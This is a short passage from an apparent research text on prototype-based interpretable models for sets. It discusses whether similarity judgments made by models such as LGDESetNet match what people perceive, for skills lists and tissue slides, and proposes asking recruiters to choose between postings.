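The existing tests on sets do not show whether the sets a model treats as similar also seem similar to people. The sufficiency tests on slides evaluated groups of patches instead of prototypes, and LGDESetNet's user study collected ratings of understanding, trust and usability.

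The gap in perceived similarity could be smaller for skills than for photographs, because a reader can see which skills two lists share. But it could be just as large, because LGDESetNet passes both lists through a small network before comparing them. Tissue slides have the same ambiguity as birds, since a patch might match a prototype because of the colour of the stain or the shape of the cells. Researchers could measure the gap for skills by asking recruiters which of two postings is closer to a prototype and comparing their choices with the model's distances. Asking for a choice would also avoid the fine rating scales that Davoodi and colleagues criticise.
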